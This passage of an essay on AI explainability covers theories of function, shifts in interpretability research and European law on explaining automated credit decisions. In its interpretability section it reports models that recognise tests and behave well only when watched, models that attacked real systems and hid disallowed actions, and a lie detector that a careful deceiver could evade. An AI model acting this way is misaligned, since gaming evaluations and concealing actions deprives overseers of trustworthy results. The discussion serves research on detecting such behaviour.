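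Cummins argued in 1975 that a part's function is what it contributes to some ability of the whole that we want to explain. If we want to explain how blood circulates, the heart's function is to pump. Making sounds is also a function of the heart if we want to explain how a body can give a doctor information through a stethoscope. Under Millikan's 1984 theory, a part's proper function is what earlier parts of its kind did that explains why they kept being reproduced. Pumping is therefore a proper function of the heart, but making sounds is not, because it played no role in why hearts were reproduced.

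The theories also treat failure differently. On Millikan's account, a diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping. This is harder to claim on Cummins's account, because a heart that can't pump contributes nothing to circulation. Kroes and Meijers treated the possibility of performing well or badly as the sign of a function. By that standard, Millikan's theory describes functions in the strict sense, while Cummins's describes causal roles.

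Interventions measure a feature's causal role relative to the output y that researchers picked. In the formula for a feature's effect, y corresponds to the ability that Cummins wants to explain. A feature's effect on the answer to a sum doesn't show that training produced the feature for that purpose.

Millikan's theory can be adapted to networks, because training also preserves what works. Training changes the weights in whatever direction reduces the network's measured error, so researchers could say that a part's function is the effect that reduced the error and so led training to shape the part as it did. The comparison isn't exact, because hearts are copies of earlier hearts, while training adjusts all the weights of a single network at once, in many small steps. Some parts may also survive only because they did little harm.

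A study of a very small language model shows that a connection can affect the model's output without improving its performance. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, start from the theory that networks represent more features than they have room to keep separate, so unrelated features may end up connected. They score each connection for effectiveness, the size of its effect on the output, and for helpfulness, which also accounts for whether the effect improves or worsens the model's performance. They call irrelevant or harmful connections interference.

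A connection that is effective but harmful has a causal role, because the model would produce different output without it. But it has no function in Millikan's sense if it is only a by-product of the lack of room. Helpfulness isn't quite the same as Millikan's function, because it measures what a connection does now, and a connection could have become useful by accident. It is still closer to Millikan's idea than a measure of effect alone, and researchers can calculate it without reconstructing the whole history of training.

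### Important to the model, important to whom?

None of these measures shows whether a part matters to a user. A model needs some of its parts to write grammatical English, and disabling them would spoil every answer, so any measure of effect or helpfulness would rank them near the top. But someone deciding whether to trust the model with loan applications would learn little from hearing about them.

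A part of a network that most users could ignore is sometimes the part an expert most needs to know about. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from Anthropic's checks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in tests, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what its developers intend, had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations that corresponded to this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%.

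This information is of no use to someone who asks the model to improve an email. It mattered to the people deciding whether to release the model, because it showed that their main result, the 0%, had measured the model's ability to recognise a test. The activations had the same causal role in both cases, and only the decision was different.

Interpretability research also answered a question about Relevance in this case, because somebody had a decision in mind and chose the rate of misaligned behaviour as the output to measure. A user's purpose enters the formula through the choice of y, but research on the network can't supply that purpose. Schut and colleagues made a similar choice when they looked for ideas in AlphaZero that grandmasters could learn, and kept only a small share of what they found.

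### How much of a network do researchers need to understand?

For years, the best-known groups in the field hoped to understand every part of a neural network. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, credits the researcher Chris Olah with one of the first systematic attempts to open the black box and "understand all its pieces". Turner and colleagues describe the ambition as reading a network the way people read a computer program. A complete account could reveal dangers that nobody had thought to test for. It would also let people check an explanation, such as the model's description of carrying the 1, against what the model actually did.

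In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and their colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had stopped pursuing this as its main goal. They were disappointed with their own and others' progress, and near-complete accounts still seemed far off. One obstacle is that when researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may compensate, so the disabled part's measured effect can be misleadingly small. Another is that tools for splitting activations into features leave an error that shows no sign of disappearing.

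The team had spent much of 2024 on one of these tools, the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. They judged progress by how accurately it reproduced the activations and how few features it needed. They now think these measures taught them little, because nobody knew how much accuracy was enough. They learned more by using the tool for specific tasks. For example, they had predicted that probes built from its features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. For Sonnet 4.5, the best method was a direction that researchers had derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

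*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* therefore recommends starting with a problem that matters for safety, finding a task that stands in for it and trying the simplest method first. Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that he had become "a big convert to probes" because they are simple and they work. The team calls more ambitious research one bet among several, but wants researchers to judge it by what it enables people to do. Terfloth and colleagues applied this standard of enabledness to their Quarto players, and in both cases it identifies explanations that are correct but useless.

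Anthropic's team moved in the same direction a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and partial answers have become more urgent. Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions that weren't allowed, and investigators want to know what led to this. Newer models, such as Lindsey's example of Claude Mythos 5.2, also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading what they write reveals less.

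One tool for this purpose translates activations into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two language models together. One turns a list of activations into a description, and the other reconstructs the activations from the description alone. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must have carried much of the information in the activations. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, such descriptions suggested that the model sometimes treated a situation as a test without saying so.

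These descriptions are much easier to read than a graph of features, but they bring back the problem with the sum, because training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction and doesn't explicitly reward a description for being readable or true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked their case studies with other methods. Anthropic already bases monitors on tools of this kind, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. Like a probe, a description shows that information is present, but an investigator still has to intervene on the model to find out whether its behaviour depended on that information.

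Some researchers still try to read networks directly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the AI company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks mix unrelated ideas in the same neuron. From preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that around 90% of the units examined have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7% of the neurons in an older model were interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

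The change is striking, but the essay presents it as a working hypothesis. The percentages also depend on what counts as one job. A stricter reader might count several jobs for a neuron that responds to the *Titanic* and, more weakly, to steam engines and sea voyages. Naming each neuron's job is only part of a full account. Othello-GPT's small rules are easy to read one at a time, but researchers still disagree about what they amount to together.

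Even a complete and correct list of neurons would be enormous, and somebody would have to pick out the ones that bear on a decision. Research that starts from a decision avoids this problem, but it can miss whatever its chosen task leaves out. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model openly reasons that it should lie. The detector could score perfectly on a test made of such cases and still fail against a model that deceives more carefully. To find that out before it matters, somebody has to study parts of the network that don't yet seem relevant to any decision.

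## Who needs which explanation, and what does the law require?

People with different tasks need to know different things about the same AI system. At Mara's bank, an engineer has to repair the scoring system when it goes wrong, a clerk has to enter Mara's details correctly, and Mara has to decide whether to apply again or complain. If explanations exist to help people with such tasks, neither knowing what nor knowing why is more important in general.

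In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) follows the philosopher Paul Humphreys in holding that a system is opaque only to particular people, those who lack the facts they would need to explain it. The same system can therefore be transparent to an engineer and opaque to an applicant.

Zednik sorts these facts using David Marr's three levels for explaining systems that process information, such as human vision. The computational level covers what a system does and why that is appropriate. The algorithmic level covers the steps it takes, and the implementational level covers where in the hardware those steps happen. One of Marr's examples was a supermarket cash register. It adds up prices, and addition is appropriate partly because the total shouldn't depend on the order in which goods are rung up. The register might add by carrying digits, as people do on paper, and the work might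 happen in metal wheels or in a chip.

The table applies the four questions to Zednik's main example, a system that learns from past customers to estimate the risk of lending to new ones.

| Person | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk who enters the data | What does it do? | It takes a date of birth, year first, and returns a number for risk. |
| Employee who decides on the loan | Why does it do that? | The number 0.794 stands for a fairly high financial risk. |
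| Regulator | Why does it do that? | It has learned to link a foreign place of birth with high risk. |
| Applicant | Why does it do that? | A low income counted against the application. |
| Engineer | How does it work, and sometimes where? | It sorts applicants into categories it has learned, one of which roughly means "foolhardy". |

Zednik uses "why" in yet another sense, for questions about what the system's numbers correspond to in the world and whether the system has picked up on the right thing. In a well-known story, probably apocryphal, a neural network learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones in photographs. The friendly tanks had been photographed in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud, and the network was sorting the pictures by weather. This is a fact about what causes the output, so it belongs to knowing what. A commander still has to draw the important conclusion,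 that they shouldn't fire on the network's advice.

Zednik thinks applicants should ask only why-questions, partly because their personal data belong to them while the processes that handle the data belong to the company. Mara's case shows a difficulty with this division. "Your income was too low" refers to her income, but the system received only a number that somebody had typed in. If that number is wrong, she needs to see the input itself, which Zednik leaves to the clerk.

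Yishan Zhou and David Danks propose a simpler division, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Different Intelligibility for Different Folks* (2020) summarises. Engineers need a causal account of the system's inner workings so they can improve it. Users, who rely on the system in their work, need to know what it can and can't do. "Affectees", the people whose lives the results affect, mainly need to know how changing the information they supply would change the result. One person can belong to different groups at different times. An explanation has value only if it serves a person's goals, and it can get in the way of someone who just wants accurate results.

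Zhou and Danks's answer is more useful to Mara than Zednik's. She learns from Zednik's that her income counted against her, and from theirs that €450 more a month would have been enough. Zhou and Danks also allow explanations for affectees to approximate how the system works. That may be fine if Mara wants to apply again, but an approximation could mislead her if she wants to prove that the bank made a mistake.

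### What if people don't know what to ask for?

Matching explanations to tasks assumes that somebody knows what the task is. Mara may ask about a cheaper loan when she needs to correct the income the bank has on file. Designers don't reliably know what people need either. Mueller and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which people typically didn't use interpretability tools as the designers had intended.

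One reply is that explanation should be a dialogue. Mueller and colleagues criticise systems that give everyone the same explanation, and recommend letting people explore and ask for more when they need it. People often need more only when something surprises them. In Alam's research with a simulated diagnosis system, explanations affected people's trust and satisfaction only at critical points, when the system was making errors or changing its diagnosis. Mara might begin by asking about cheaper loans, notice an income of €2,400 in the answer and ask where the figure came from. Some researchers have also proposed programs that criticise a user's plan, which could raise questions the user hadn't thought of.

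This is a good reply, but someone still has to start the dialogue. In the Quarto studies, explainers covered fewer topics when listeners gave only neutral signals, so a quiet applicant might learn very little. A bank should volunteer some information, starting with the details about the applicant that it used. Mara is the person most likely to spot a mistake in them, but she can't ask about one she has no reason to suspect.

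### Does the bank owe Mara its reasons?

A list of what people need to know for their tasks doesn't settle what they have a right to know. *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (2021) makes a related criticism of Zednik's framework, arguing that social and normative values matter as well as people's need for knowledge. A regulator who learns that the system links foreign birth with risk still has to judge whether a bank may use that link.

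Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that institutions with power over people owe them two explanations. A causal explanation tells them which rules the institution applied and how these led to the decision. A normative explanation gives the reasons in favour of the rules. The argument covers human bureaucracies as well as algorithms, and its first example is Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns what crime he has supposedly committed or how the court works. He therefore can't avoid punishment by obeying the rules or show that anyone has misapplied them.

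In 2009, Washington, D.C., introduced a model called IMPACT to identify poorly performing teachers. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to explain why. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain.

Vredenburgh bases the right on an interest in "informed self-advocacy", which consists of three abilities. The first is representation, or telling decision-makers about your interests and values, for example when they write the rules. The second is agency, or planning your behaviour around the rules to reach your goals. The third is accountability, or getting decision-makers to correct mistakes and unfairness. Mara uses agency if she chooses a longer term to qualify for the loan, and accountability if she makes the bank correct its record of her income.

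According to *The Right to Explanation*, an interest creates a right only if the interest is weighty, widespread and under threat, the right would protect it better than the alternatives, and the burden on others would be tolerable. The argument applies to hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid, including private ones that control important goods. Banks seem to qualify, because many people can't carry out their plans without credit.

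The causal explanation belongs to knowing what, and the normative one justifies a rule. Neither directly tells Mara why the rule matters to her now, which agency depends on knowing. With four inputs and a short list of rates, she can work out for herself that a 54-month term would get her the loan. If there were hundreds of inputs, she probably couldn't, and a full statement of the rules would do little for her agency. The bank's reasons would help her more with representation and accountability. As with MYCIN's tetracycline rule, someone who knows the reason for a rule can argue that it doesn't apply to an unusual case.

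Taylor (2023) objects in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation* that the reasons for wanting such explanations require something that is difficult, if not impossible, to get from automated systems. Taylor recommends judging automated decision-making by its outcomes instead.

This objection is weak in the case of Mara's bank, where somebody wrote the rule and presumably had reasons for it. It is much stronger for a neural network, because training sets the weights and nobody has a reason for any particular one. The bank could justify using a network that predicts defaults well, but it couldn't justify how the network treated one detail in Mara's application. A defender of the right could reply that banks shouldn't use such networks for loans, but would then have to show that giving them up wouldn't do too much harm. Judging outcomes can also miss mistakes in individual cases. An audit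 might show that the bank turns down reliable borrowers from one district too often, but Mara wouldn't learn from it that the bank had the wrong figure for her income.

### What European data protection law requires

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, lets Mara see the personal data the bank uses about her. If a decision is fully automated and affects her significantly, she can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" and information about "the significance and the envisaged consequences" for her. The regulation's introductory text gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision. Information about the logic falls under knowing what, while information about the significance and consequences comes close to knowing why.

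The Court of Justice of the European Union considered the first of these phrases in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy. The agency told CK only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

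An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had broken the law, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. CK went to another court, which asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert's answer included her data, the mathematical formula and the value the agency had given her for each factor. So that CK could check these, the expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers.

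The Court of Justice instead held that CK has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither disclosing an algorithm or another complex formula nor describing every step is concise and intelligible enough to meet this requirement. A company must provide the explanation even if its system is complicated. For a credit profile, the Court suggested that it may be enough to tell people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result.

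The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access when it would reveal a trade secret. A company that wants to protect a secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests. In law, therefore, owning the process does not by itself limit what applicants can ask, although Zednik treated it as a reason for such a limit.

The judges compared translations of the word "meaningful" in the GDPR. The Dutch and Portuguese versions call for useful information and the Romanian for relevant information, while the Spanish and Polish emphasise the information's importance. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so an explanation that Mara understands but can't use would arguably fall short. However, the judges mainly had in mind people using an explanation to express a view on a decision and contest it. That is a form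 of enabledness, but it differs from knowing how to get a loan.

Suppose Mara's bank writes that it considered her income, credit score, loan amount and term. It adds that her income counted against her most, and that it would have approved the loan if she had earned €2,850. This would probably satisfy the Court. The bank wouldn't have to mention that a term of 54 months would also have worked, or what each option would cost her. It probably wouldn't have to explain why it requires 85 points either. Under the official guidelines that the Court cites, companies should give either the rationale for a decision or the criteria behind it, whereas Vredenburgh demands both.

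The letter also wouldn't show that €2,400 was the wrong income. To find that out, Mara would have to use her separate right to see her data. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), an essay on the gap between this law and its results, reports that researchers in Germany have shown that the most popular explanation methods can't show whether a decision was wrong. For example, an explanation can correctly describe how the system got from the wrong income to a refusal without revealing the typing error.

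The judgment says little about significance and consequences, because the Austrian court hadn't asked about them. It only notes that, according to the guidelines, this information should come with "real, tangible examples". The case therefore did least to clarify the part of Article 15 that is closest to knowing why.

The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, but they were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Other laws also apply to credit. La Pause Info's *Crédit refusé après une analyse automatisée* (2026) reports that since 20 November 2026 people in France who are refused credit after an automated analysis can ask for an explanation and a human review of the decision.

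### What the AI Act adds

The GDPR's right to information about the logic applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, so it may not cover a bank if an employee looks at the score and then makes a real decision. Article 86 of the EU AI Act can cover such cases. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk AI system, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way that they think harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation to explain clearly the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

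Mara could learn from this whether the system refused her or only recommended that an employee do so, which would help her decide what to challenge. The table compares what she could expect to learn under the two laws, assuming both apply to her.

| What Mara wants to know | GDPR | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing what: which details the bank used | Yes | Perhaps, if they are main elements |
| Knowing what: how they led to the refusal | Yes, in a concise form | The main elements only |
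| Knowing what: the parts played by the system and by employees | Only that the decision was automated | Yes |
| Knowing why: what the decision means for her | Yes, but the judgment doesn't define how much | Not explicitly |
| Knowing why: a change that would have got her the loan | Possibly, as one acceptable explanation | Not explicitly |
| Knowing why: which change she can afford | No | No |
| Justification: why the bank requires 85 points | Probably not | Unclear |

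It is doubtful that Mara can use Article 86 yet. The European Union amended the AI Act in July 2026 without changing this article, and the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms. But the amendment postponed the rules for classifying many systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. These include credit assessment systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 therefore formally applies, but it depends on classification rules that don't yet apply. Mara could argue that the article requires only that the Act list her bank's type of system, which it already does, but the bank would have a strong reply.

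Another part of the amendment covers high-risk systems that are already on the market or in use before the classification rules apply. The Act will apply to their operators only if the systems' designs change significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030, but those of private banks do not. If Mara's bank keeps its present scoring system without significant design changes, she may never be able to use Article 86 against it.
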